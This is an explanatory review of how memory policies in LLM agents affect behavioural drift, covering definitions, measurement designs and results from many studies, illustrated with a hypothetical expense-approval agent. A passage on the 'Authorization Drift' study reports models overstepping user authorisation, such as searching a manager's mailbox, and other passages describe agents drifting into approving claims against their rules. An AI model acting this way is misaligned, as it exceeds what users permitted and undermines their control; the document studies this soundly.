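# Limited and Unlimited Memory in LLM Agents: Effects on Behavioural Stability

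## What is a memory policy, and when has an agent drifted?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to carry out tasks. The model reads a prompt and chooses an action, such as approving a payment, and the software around the model (the harness) performs it. Many agents now work through long streams of separate tasks and keep notes from earlier tasks to use in later ones. A memory policy is the rule for what an agent writes down, what it sees again later, and what it discards. Because old notes influence new decisions, an agent's behaviour can change over months even if the model stays the same. Memory policies range from keeping everything to discarding most of it, and engineers would like to know which ones keep behaviour steadier and what trade-offs they involve.

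### Where the memory is

The model itself retains nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same however often people use it. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise says that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every call. A chatbot gets a user's name right ten minutes into a conversation because the software put the earlier messages back into the prompt.

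Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, which saves the developer some work but doesn't change the model. A developer using OpenAI's service can pass the identifier of an earlier response instead of its text, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the chain as input.

### One cycle

Suppose a company uses an agent to approve expense claims. Under its standing instructions, the agent must limit hotels to $150 a night, require a receipt for anything above $25, and send doubtful cases to a manager. Two claims come in every day, so the agent finishes claim 100 at the end of day 50. Claim 101, for a $46 taxi ride with no receipt, arrives the next morning.

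The harness first reads some records of earlier claims from the store, which is everything the agent has kept outside the model, and places them in the prompt with the instructions and the new claim, number 101. These records are the view for this decision. The model then acts. Suppose it approves the claim because the employee landed after midnight. The agent writes a record: taxi, $46, no receipt, approved, late arrival. Finally, it discards whatever the policy no longer allows it to keep, which is the record of claim 81 under a rolling window of 20. When claim 102 arrives, the model may read the record of the agent's lenient decision on claim 101.

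Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a commercial version. The model, Claude, requests a list of the files in its memory directory, opens the relevant ones, does the task and saves what it has learned for use in later conversations. The developer's application carries out each file operation, so the memory is stored entirely on the developer's side.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the cycle as an update rule:

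M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is the record of what happened in that session, and U is the write function, which includes any model, prompts and word budget the memory system uses. For the expense agent, each claim is one session. U discards a record by leaving it out of M(t+1).

The rule covers writing but not acting. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, supplies the missing half, which in simplified form is

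a(t) = π(x(t), R(M(t), x(t)))

where x(t) is the new input, R picks the view out of the store, and π is the model choosing the action a(t). H(t) contains a(t), so the two equations form a loop. Decisions shape what the agent writes, and what it has written shapes later decisions. One bad write, Du warns, can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

A memory policy is the pair U and R. A developer can fix both as hard rules, let the model manage its own memory through tool calls, or train it to do so.

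### The policies

The table applies six policies to the expense agent at the end of day 50.

| Policy | Rule | In the store after claim 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Every task starts with the same prompt and nothing from earlier tasks | Nothing |
| Rolling window, k = 20 | Keep only the most recent 20 records | Claims 81–100 |
| Time-to-live (TTL), 30 days | Delete each record when it reaches 30 days of age | Claims 41–100 |
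| Capped store, 50 records | When the store is full, remove a record by a set rule | 50 records: claims 51–100 if the oldest goes first |
| Compaction, every 20 claims | A model replaces older records with a shorter summary | One page of summary, after five rounds of writing |
| Append-only | Add every record, remove none | Claims 1–100 |

A window limits only the number of records, while a TTL limits only their age. With steady traffic they look like the same policy at two sizes, but changes in traffic affect them differently. If the company shuts for 31 days, the TTL store is empty when work resumes, while the window still holds the last 20 claims from before the break. If 200 claims arrive in one busy week, the TTL store keeps all of them, while the window keeps only the last 20, perhaps half a day's work.

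How a capped store behaves depends heavily on its removal rule. If the harness always removes the oldest record first, a cap of 50 is a rolling window of 50 records. If it removes the least-used record first, claim 3 can survive indefinitely, provided the harness keeps retrieving it. Very old records can therefore still influence the agent despite a strict size limit. This is even more true of compaction. The summary stays one page long, but a sentence in it may derive from claim 1 through five rounds of writing, in each of which a model had to guess what would matter later.

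Working systems combine these rules. OpenAI deletes response objects after 30 days by default, a plain TTL, but exempts conversation objects and their contents. Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, expire five minutes after the last request, regardless of when they were written. The memory stores described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* hold at most 2,000 memories of up to 100 kB each. For long-running agents, Anthropic suggests using memory files alongside compaction to preserve information that must not be lost when the context is summarised.

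### A limit on the store is not a limit on the view

If the expense agent has append-only memory and the harness retrieves the five past claims most similar to each new one, the store has no limit but the view is limited to five records. The prompt contains five records after claim 100 and still contains five after claim 10,000, but by then they are selected from 10,000 records instead of 100.

In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) use separate symbols to distinguish the whole repository from the part an agent retrieves at a given step. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further and treat memory as a policy over the history visible to the model, regardless of the underlying data structure. They say an evaluator should declare how the harness formats past events, which of them it retains and retrieves,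 whether anything persists between tasks, and how it reports failed actions back to the model. A field that is logged but not shown to the model has no effect on its behaviour. If the expense agent's store dates every record but the harness removes the dates, the model cannot distinguish yesterday's claim from one made two years ago.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues tested a simple retrieval system that keeps the raw history and fetches passages by similarity. After 50 sessions it had lost none of its stored facts, but accuracy on those facts had fallen by 37 percentage points since session 8, with both gpt-4o-mini and the newer gpt-6-luna. Similar passages had often taken the right passage's place in the prompt. It would be wrong to class this result as an effect of unlimited memory, because accuracy fell as a result of the prompt holding only part of the store.

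Experiments often vary only one of the two limits, or vary both together. *AgenticSTS* (2026) limits the view by bounding memory at the moment of decision. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare eight memory designs that differ in retention, retrieval and summarisation at once, so ranking them cannot isolate the effect of store size. In one condition, Zhu, Ro and colleagues separate the two limits more cleanly by leaving the agent's store unchanged and replacing its retrieval step with an ideal one. A claim that limited memory steadies an agent should state how much the agent keeps and how much of that reaches the prompt.

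### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in how an agent responds to the same input, beyond random variation. Let p(a | x, M) be the probability that the agent takes action a on input x when its memory is M. The expense agent has drifted over its first 100 claims if p(a | x, M(1)) and p(a | x, M(101)) differ for the same claim x and the difference does not disappear a few claims later.

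Suppose that on day 1 the agent refers a claim for a $46 taxi ride without a receipt to a manager nine times out of ten. By day 50, its memory store is full of approvals it granted because of late flights and broken card machines. The agent has drifted if it now approves the same claim nine times out of ten and keeps doing so, even though its instructions still require a receipt.

The definition specifies the "same input" because an agent's behaviour can also change when its inputs do. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent over one Enron employee's mailbox, 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse and the topics grew more sensitive. Safety violations accumulated for the agent with memory, but also for a no-memory agent, which retrieves nothing and so cannot have drifted through its memory. Because a cumulative count can only go up, the evidence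 that harder emails produce more violations by themselves comes from the comparison with the no-memory agent. Similarly, the expense agent has not changed if it rejects more claims in December because employees submit worse claims that month.

Random variation is easy to mistake for change. If the agent gets the taxi claim ten times with an identical prompt and approves it once, that one approval is noise, and the next ten trials will probably look much the same. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. Those figures count any change of wording, so they probably overstate how often a decision would flip.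 They still rule out comparing one answer from day 1 with one answer from day 50. (How to make the comparison properly is a matter for the measurement methods.)

An agent that reads kilometres as miles on claim 4 and again on claim 96 is making an error, but it has not drifted, because its behaviour has not changed. Memory-related failures can also look like this, so it helps to check what the same model does without the records. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' cases, a student reported an A- and asked a registrar's assistant to confirm that a course waiver was now fully approved. The agent said it was approved and gave a class section and a July 20 deadline, all copied from an earlier approval in its memory. The researchers attributed a violation to memory only if the same model had answered the same email safely without retrieved records.

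Wanted learning is harder to separate from drift because it also fits the definition. Suppose the finance department tells the expense agent on day 30 that the hotel limit is now $180. The agent records this and approves a $170 room that it would have refused on day 1. Its response to the same input has changed permanently and by more than noise, but nobody would want to prevent the change. Learning differs from drift because the change has a reason outside the agent's own habits, such as a new fact or an instruction from someone entitled to give one, and is limited to cases where that reason applies. Measuring behaviour alone can't establish this, because someone has to know what the right answer is.

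The condition about scope matters in practice. Suppose a sales director asks the agent to approve small sales claims without checking them until the end of the quarter. Following that instruction is learning, but it becomes drift if the agent also approves a lawyer's hotel bill the following month because the same note is still in the prompt. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios of roughly this kind, in which stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness were irrelevant to the task. Across eight models, agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 with such memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

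Learning can also go out of date. Say finance restores the $150 limit on day 45 and nobody tells the agent. Its note about $180 is now a stale record, meaning that it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. The agent still approves $170 rooms, as it did on day 40, but those approvals are now wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge like this often fails without any sign because it still looks relevant to the question.

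Other authors define drift differently, which makes results hard to compare by label. The definition above counts Nicholson's "baseline behavioural drift" as noise. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses the word for progressive degradation without any change to the model's parameters, so harmless changes in behaviour don't count. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) applies "memory drift" to the stored text, as when repeated rewriting turns a mild user preference into a stronger one that the user never expressed. Stored text and behaviour can change independently. A distorted summary doesn't affect behaviour if the harness never retrieves it, and an append-only store of accurate records can still make an agent lenient.

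### Change within a run and divergence between runs

A run is one agent's history from a fresh start. Drift happens within a run, while run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated runs from the same setup. Drift can occur without run-to-run variation, and vice versa.

Suppose two copies of the expense agent process the same 100 claims. At claim 3, by chance, one copy approves a taxi ride without a receipt and the other refers it to a manager. Each copy records its decision and reads its own record at claim 4, and by claim 15 one is lenient and the other strict. Without memory, the chance difference at claim 3 could not have affected claim 4. If neither copy changes after claim 15, someone who watched only one of them from then on would call it stable, even though the two copies treat the same employee differently. Every copy could instead grow lenient at the same pace, so that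 they agree with each other throughout while all of them drift.

Average outcomes can hide changes in individual runs. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) uses LLM agents to represent income groups in a traffic simulation. When the researchers replaced the full dialogue history with a bounded memory, the average outcome stayed broadly close to the original for the middle- and high-income groups, but more individual runs ended up far from the rest, especially for the low-income group. The researchers tentatively suggest that the full history had given each agent a steadier baseline for comparing its options.

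## How can drift caused by memory be measured?

Counting an agent's mistakes each month can show whether its error rate is rising, but not whether memory is the cause. Suppose the expense agent gets 4% of claims wrong in its first month and 9% in its third. Its memory grew in the meantime, but the third month's claims were also full of foreign receipts and shared dinners from a sales conference in Lisbon. The error rate could have risen just as much without memory, as it did for the no-memory agent reading Enron's emails. The provider may also have updated the model, or the agent may have made more mistakes that month by chance. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

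### Fixed probes for saved memories

A fixed-probe test controls for the changing tasks. The researcher writes 100 test claims, saves a copy of the agent's memory after it has handled 20 claims and another after 100, and runs the agent on the same test claims with each copy. The harness must not store the answers, because the agent would then read its earlier answers when it reached later test claims, and the test itself would cause drift. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this design, with read-only copies of memory.

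Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, applied the same idea within single long coding sessions, where the agent accumulates a conversation instead of a store of past tasks. They copied one session at 12 points, asked each copy questions such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the questions didn't affect the original session. Models that normally answer that they have no preferences often named a favourite. This change was often present at the earliest point and didn't grow steadily afterwards, so comparing only the middle and end of the session could have missed it. Measurements of drift should therefore include a copy saved very early.

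A restored copy also has to behave like the agent it came from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this in a test environment whose tools fail at random, using a scripted policy in place of a model. Restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing copies only with each other would have missed this fault, because copies of the same state agreed in all 24 states. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed, and restoring that position removed every difference.

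### A twin without memory

The twin is a no-memory agent that runs on the same model with the same instructions and receives the same inputs at the same time. Suppose its error rate on live claims rises from 4% to 7% while the expense agent's rises from 4% to 9%. Three of the expense agent's five added points then come from something the two agents share, probably the harder claims, and the other two come from memory. This subtraction assumes that memory does the same harm on easy and hard claims. If old records mislead the agent mainly about foreign receipts, the conference and the memory together caused those two points.

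In a fixed-probe test, the twin has no memory that could change, so its answers should stay about the same from month to month. If they change by more than chance would explain, someone has changed the model or the harness.

However, the twin also has a shorter prompt, so a difference between the two agents could come from the records' content or merely from the extra text. Dabas and colleagues gave the comparison agent neutral memories and counted only the excess errors. Ding and colleagues used meaningless filler of the same length as the real conversation. They also tried shuffled text from the real session and text from unrelated sessions, and both shifted the model's manner about as much as the true history did. So the effect came from having real working content in the prompt, and they could not attribute it to the events of one session. Loading the expense agent with another company's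 claims would be a similar check.

### Repeated runs

A single run can be misleading, even with fixed probes and a twin. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at coding tasks, with each set-up run ten times. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

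Those coding agents started every task afresh. In an agent with memory, a chance difference on one task can carry over to the next, so a repeated run has to start from an empty store and go through the whole history again. Putting the probes to one saved memory ten times measures something else. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate the two sources of spread:

variance of a measured score = σ² + τ²

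Here σ² is the noise from testing the same saved memory repeatedly, and τ² is the variance in true quality between the memories that different runs produce.

Suppose five runs of the expense agent process the same 100 claims. The table shows what percentage of the 100 probe claims each run approved at two memory ages.

| Run | Memory after claim 20 | Memory after claim 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
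| 1 | 47 | 53 | +6 |
| 2 | 33 | 41 | +8 |
| 3 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| 4 | 39 | 47 | +8 |
| 5 | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Mean | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

A researcher who had only run 3 would report no drift, and one who had only run 2 would report a shift of eight points. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed on each side of a comparison:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

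Δ is the true shift the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a real shift. With a shift of five points and a standard deviation of five, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 / 5)² × 25 = 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs at each memory age. Detecting a two-point shift would take nearly 100 runs at each age.

Asking more questions doesn't help much if most of the spread lies between runs. Suppose the variance within runs, σ², is 4 and the variance between runs, τ², is 21. Asking every probe four times cuts σ² to 1, but it only reduces the number of runs needed from 16 to 14, and asking more often won't reduce it further.

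Pairing each run's early and late results can further reduce the number of runs needed. The formula treats the two memory ages as separate groups of runs, but here the same five runs supplied both columns. Runs that were lenient early mostly stayed lenient, so the changes vary less between runs than the approval rates do. Based on those changes, about six runs would be enough to detect a five-point shift. Pairing loses this advantage if chance events between claims 20 and 100 change which runs are lenient.

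Real agents can vary much more between runs than this example. Zeng and colleagues ran methods in which agents improve by rewriting their own prompts, skills or memories, and found values of τ from 0 to 12.3 points. At the top of that range, detecting a five-point shift would take about 95 runs without pairing. Only 6 of the 171 published results they surveyed averaged over more than one such run.

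### Telling chance from tendency

A small spread between repeats is weaker evidence than it looks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each of which had a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the user had authorised. For instance, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. Across four runs of the tasks, the standard deviation of each model's overall rate of overstepping was below 0.02.

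But an agent that tossed a fair coin on every task would produce almost the same figure, because luck averages out over 648 tasks. It is more telling to look at which tasks went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of attempts. If every task had carried that same 57% risk each time, about 97% of tasks would have gone wrong at least once in four attempts. In fact 66% did, and on those tasks the model overstepped about 86% of the time. So it had a tendency to overstep on particular tasks. (A low rate is not proof of restraint, since the model that overstepped least also completed the fewest tasks.)

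All this overstepping happened within single tasks, with no stored memory carried between them. The study therefore measures a tendency that an agent may have from the start, whereas drift caused by memory is a change in such tendencies. The same check still works on the expense agent's probes. If the extra approvals fall on the same few claims in most runs, the agent has probably picked up a specific habit, such as excusing late taxis. If they fall on different claims each time, it has become more lenient in general.

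### Interference

An approval rate can also stay flat while behaviour changes. If memory makes the expense agent more lenient about taxis and stricter about hotels, the two changes may cancel out. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, proposes a measure that avoids this, called interference: the expected divergence between an agent's policies before and after a memory update. In the notation used for drift, it is

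I(t) = E[ D( p(· | x, M(t)), p(· | x, M(t+1)) ) ]

where D is some measure of distance between two sets of action probabilities, and the average runs over inputs x that the agent could already handle. Suppose D is total variation distance, which for two possible actions is just the change in the probability of either. If an update raises the chance of approving the $46 taxi claim from 10% to 30%, then D is 0.2 for that claim. If it does the same to one claim in ten and leaves the rest alone, interference is 0.02.

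Inhar argues that interference depends on how much an update's changes overlap with what later tasks retrieve. If the expense agent keeps separate files on hotels, taxis and meals, changing the hotel file can't affect a taxi claim if the harness never loads that file for it, because the prompt stays the same. If the harness loads the hotel file for 30% of claims, interference from that update is at most 0.3. This holds only if the update doesn't alter which files the harness picks.

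Low interference at each update doesn't guarantee low drift. A hundred updates with an interference of 0.01 each could, if they all pushed the same way, change the agent's behaviour completely. Large updates could also undo one another and leave no lasting change. And the measure, like the definition of drift, also counts wanted learning. (*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same word for competition between stored memories over a single decision.)

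Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, measured something closely related to interference. They replayed decisions from simulated household tasks with and without one candidate memory in the prompt, and compared the model's preferences among types of action. They measured the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. Most of the 2,785 candidate memories scored close to zero, and a small minority had large effects. The score measures the size of an effect but not its direction. Some memories of successful decisions made the agent less likely to repeat them, and some memories of failures made it more likely to fail the same way.

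Their system discards a memory of a success if its divergence score is below 0.05. The taxi claim's move from 10% to 30% approval scores about 0.047 on that scale. A shift that a finance department would care about can therefore look negligible as a divergence, so it makes sense to report the change in the decision too.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's Agent Stability Index, published in January 2026, combines 12 measures of a multi-agent system into one number. Response consistency makes up 30% of the index, tool use 25%, coordination between agents 25%, and a group covering output length, new kinds of error and human intervention the remaining 20%. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and Rath counts a system as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

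In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, and human interventions roughly triple. Rath did not observe deployed agents, so these figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and do not estimate how much real agents drift. The comparison is also partly circular, because it compares workflows with low and high index scores, and the index is calculated partly from the rate of human intervention.

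The index could still be useful for monitoring, but its weights can hide a serious change. Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs makes up only a tenth of the total, so if it fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.90, well above the threshold. The index could also raise a false alarm, because several of its measures, such as how often the agent uses each tool, come from live traffic and would shift during the month of the sales conference.

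### What a single score hides

Some failures matter most the first time they happen, so it is useful to measure how long an agent runs before one occurs. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung recorded how long agents kept choosing to delay a reward over 20 steps, and plotted the share that had not yet given in. For the expense agent, the equivalent would be the number of claims it handles before its first approval that breaks the receipt rule. Such a curve falls even without drift, because an agent with a constant 1% risk of failure per claim has a 63% chance of failing at least once by claim 100. A rise in the risk per claim among runs that haven't failed yet would be evidence of drift, provided the claims are equally difficult.

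Most evaluations of memory instead report average accuracy. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, built SeqMem-Eval to separate several things that this average mixes together. It measures accuracy on the stream of tasks as memory grows, and accuracy on held-out tasks that never enter memory. It also goes back to old tasks. Backward transfer is the average of

A(x(i), M(i+h)) − A(x(i), M(i))

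where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h is the number of later updates. A negative value means that later memories made the agent worse at earlier tasks. Forgetting compares the later answer with the best result the agent achieved on that task in between.

The measures often disagree. With the Qwen3-8B model on a test of programming interfaces, the G-Memory system raised accuracy on the stream from 64.5% to 80.8%, but accuracy on held-out tasks was 67.5% with it and 67.8% without memory. Judged by the stream score alone, the agent would have seemed to have learned something general. Memory of only the most recent tasks sometimes produced negative backward transfer once older tasks had left the window. For most methods, forgetting grew with more updates.

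SeqMem-Eval also reports how far the running average ends below its own peak, which needs more careful interpretation. On the household tasks, a method called Agent Workflow Memory finished at 51.4%, close to the 52.9% of the agent without memory, but 48.6 points below its peak. Its peak was therefore 100%, which a running average can reach only before the first failure, so an easy or lucky start could explain much of the fall.

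The forgetting score has a similar problem, because it takes the best of several results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and its memory makes no difference. Over two checks, it succeeds at least once 75% of the time but passes the final check only 50% of the time, so its forgetting score is 0.25 even though it has forgotten nothing. More checks would push the score higher. Running the same checks on an agent without memory would show how much of the measured forgetting is noise.

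## Does an agent without memory stay the same?

Memory can't make a no-memory agent drift, because its memory is always empty. The agent starts every task with the same prompt, so p(a | x, M(1)) equals p(a | x, M(101)) for every input x. If the expense agent has a 10% chance of approving the $46 taxi claim on day 1, it still has a 10% chance on day 50, even if it approved ten similar claims in between.

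Copies of the agent can't come to behave differently from one another either. Each decision is independent and has the same probability of approval, so if several copies each handle 100 claims like this one, their approval rates will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over 10,000 claims each, it shrinks to 0.3 points. In the formula for the variance of a measured score, τ² is zero, so all the spread is noise.

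The agent also repeats its mistakes, because no correction carries over to the next claim. All of this assumes that the model, the harness and the work stay the same.

### What can still change its behaviour

Sampling alone can make an agent look inconsistent. In *PICon* (2026), researchers asked agents playing fixed characters the same basic questions in two sessions, clearing the conversation in between. Consistency between sessions varied widely from one group of agents to another. An agent called Consistent LLM had a mean score of 0.31 at the default settings. The score was 0.15 when the researchers made the model always choose its most probable next token and also shuffled the questions. Each question becomes part of the prompt for the next, so shuffling changed the prompts, and different answers would be expected.

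The provider may also replace the model, which could change the agent's behaviour. Ding and colleagues tested the effect of coding sessions by scoring answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. In a September 2026 extension, they reported that a real coding session lowered Claude Opus 5's score by 1.20 points compared with meaningless filler, while GPT-6's score barely changed. A company that switched between these models could see behaviour change even with the same prompts and no memory.

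Changes in input can also alter an agent's behaviour. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured the personality traits of several LLM systems five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. When the researchers placed the same systems in scenarios involving particular locations or life events, their trait scores shifted by amounts that depended on the model.

### Drift within one long session

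An agent without memory still has a prompt that grows during a task. If the expense agent spends an afternoon discussing one disputed claim with an employee, the prompt for its fortieth reply is very different from the prompt for its first.

A model's behaviour can change as a conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. A common hypothesis is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation gets longer.

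Newer models drift as well. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated how strongly the latest messages showed ADHD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 messages, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, although the character description was in the system prompt.

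The researchers then tested several corrections in 200 conversations each. Repeating the whole description three times left the final score at 13.2, and a two-sentence reminder on the same schedule left it at 10.9. The best method used a separate model to compare recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and write an instruction about whatever had faded or become exaggerated. This left the final score at 18.9, so even the best correction only slowed the decline.

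This was a live conversation rather than a fixed-probe test, so changes of topic may have caused some of the fall. However, they would not explain why repeating the description helped.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one long coding session, and the answers of 17 moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner. Unlike the student character, which faded as the conversation went on, this shift was typically present early. It also went in a different direction, away from the models' trained default, so a general pull back towards that default can't explain it. The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points, but five judge models disagreed even about whether the average was positive or negative.

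An agent without memory starts each task from the original prompt, so any such drift ends with the task. An agent with memory might carry the drift into the next session by reading a record it wrote after its behaviour had shifted.

### Does memory make an agent's character steadier?

Many developers add memory partly to make agents more consistent. Luo and colleagues describe two ways it could help. Memory can turn past interactions into lasting character traits, and it can keep an agent focused on a high-level goal when it would otherwise choose whatever looks best at the next step. On this view, an agent without memory is less stable than one with it.

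*Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tested part of this idea. The researchers' platform simulates conversations in elderly care, and they wanted its characters' personalities to stay the same from one conversation to the next. They created agents to play three older adults and three healthcare providers, each with target scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They ran each agent five times through ten scenarios, such as a family conflict or a move to assisted living, and scored the 300 responses from each version of the system for the five traits.

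The simplest version had only a personality description in its prompt. The second added a short-term memory of up to 100 dialogue turns and a long-term database of events, facts and beliefs. The third also had a diagram linking the character's history to their core beliefs, coping strategies and reactions. The fourth added fine-tuning on material from a survey of older people in China.

The main consistency measure was Cronbach's alpha:

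α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items meant to measure one trait. If the items rise and fall together from one response to another, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their separate variances, and α approaches 1. If they are unrelated, α is about 0. The researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is high when repeated tests give an agent nearly the same scores. Finally, they measured how accurately the agents could be told apart.

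| Version | Cronbach's α | ICC | Agents told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| + memory | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| + belief diagram | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| + fine-tuning | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

Adding memory made almost no difference to α (p = 1.000 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the confidence intervals for the first two ICC values overlap almost completely. The agents became easier to tell apart, but the effect may be small. All four percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 cases, in which memory would have added two correct answers.

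Wang and colleagues explain that remembering an event doesn't settle how a character should interpret the next one. An agent may recall its hospital stay perfectly and still be anxious about it in one run and cheerful in another. The belief diagram connects what the agent remembers to how it interprets new events, and the large gain in α fits that explanation. They also suggest that memory can add variation by giving the model more material to choose from, but in their own results consistency did not fall when they added memory.

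The experiment doesn't rule out the opposing view. Every version had the personality description in its prompt, which left little for memory to stabilise. The researchers didn't test the belief diagram without memory or compare newer memories with older ones. They measured consistency when a scenario was repeated, not drift over months of use.

*MemoryForge* (2026) offers better evidence that memory can keep an agent's behaviour stable. The system generates a character's life history, and the model retrieves relevant memories from it during a conversation. With GPT-5.4-Mini, this method scored 4.548 for persona consistency, against 4.319 for a simple character card. But the life history is closer to a long, searchable character description than to a record of the agent's own decisions. Because it was complete before the agent started work, it can't fill up with lenient approvals and make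 the agent more lenient.

*PERMA* (2026) also reports that most memory systems beat plain retrieval by linking related interactions into a "persistent persona state" that describes the user. Remembering that an employee prefers aisle seats makes an agent's service more consistent, but this is weak evidence that the agent's own standards stay the same.

A fault in a personal agent called Paul allowed a more direct test of whether conversation history alone can maintain an agent's persona. In February 2026, Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the harness, which put the character description in the system prompt when a session began but kept only the conversation history when the session resumed. When he reproduced the fault with the same release of the model,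 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, for instance by denying that the user was talking to Paul. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the harness included the description every time.

History sometimes preserved the character after the description was removed. When that history was a conversation with a person and contained many details about Paul, none of 20 agents lost the character. When a single automated status check replaced the conversation, agents lost the character in all ten sessions. This history came from within one session rather than from a store of past tasks, but it suggests that the anchoring effect depends heavily on what the history contains. A fixed description in every prompt was more reliable, and an agent without memory can have one too.

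Some of the failures were also hard to see. Ordinary conversation sometimes resumed after the user corrected the agent, but when Fraile Navarro then asked these agents who he was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 when the description was in place.

### Low drift scores without useful answers

An agent without memory can also look stable because it keeps following outdated instructions. If finance raises the hotel limit to $180 on day 30 and nobody edits the standing instructions, the no-memory expense agent keeps refusing $170 rooms even though they are now within the limit.

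*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) reports a small test in which agents running on GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly for persistence across simulated sessions, both with and without retrieved memories. The agents also scored zero for reliably stating their assigned name and role, so this result, too, is weak evidence that they stayed the same.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues show the problem on a larger scale, using a benchmark of 234 scenarios in which facts change over many conversations. In one, a user sets a rule that quarterly bonuses under $1,900 stay in the checking account and those over $6,200 go towards a retirement contribution. A $7,017 bonus arrives, and the user says they are making the retirement contribution. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks whether to make the retirement contribution "like last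 time, right?" The correct answer is to leave the money in checking, because the bonus is under $1,900.

For each of 322 questions, the researchers prepared a short list of plausible answers, including the current one and an outdated one. The agent never saw the list. Their "drift rate" is the share of all questions that the agent answered with outdated information. It measures errors about facts at one moment, so an agent can score badly without any change in its behaviour. The table shows results for the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. StateMem, the researchers' own system, marks facts as replaced when newer ones arrive.

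| | No memory | Full history in prompt | StateMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | 1 | 48 | 117 |
| Outdated answer | 18 | 206 | 158 |
| Another listed answer | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| No listed answer | 303 | 64 | 36 |
| Drift rate | 5.6% | 64.0% | 49.1% |
| Outdated share of listed answers | 95% | 80% | 55% |

The no-memory agent has by far the lowest drift rate, but it gave only one correct answer. On 303 questions, its response matched no plausible option. Excluding those questions, it has the worst result of the three agents, though the remaining 19 answers are too few for a firm comparison. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B model, its drift rate was 24.2%, and it gave two correct answers and 242 that matched no option.

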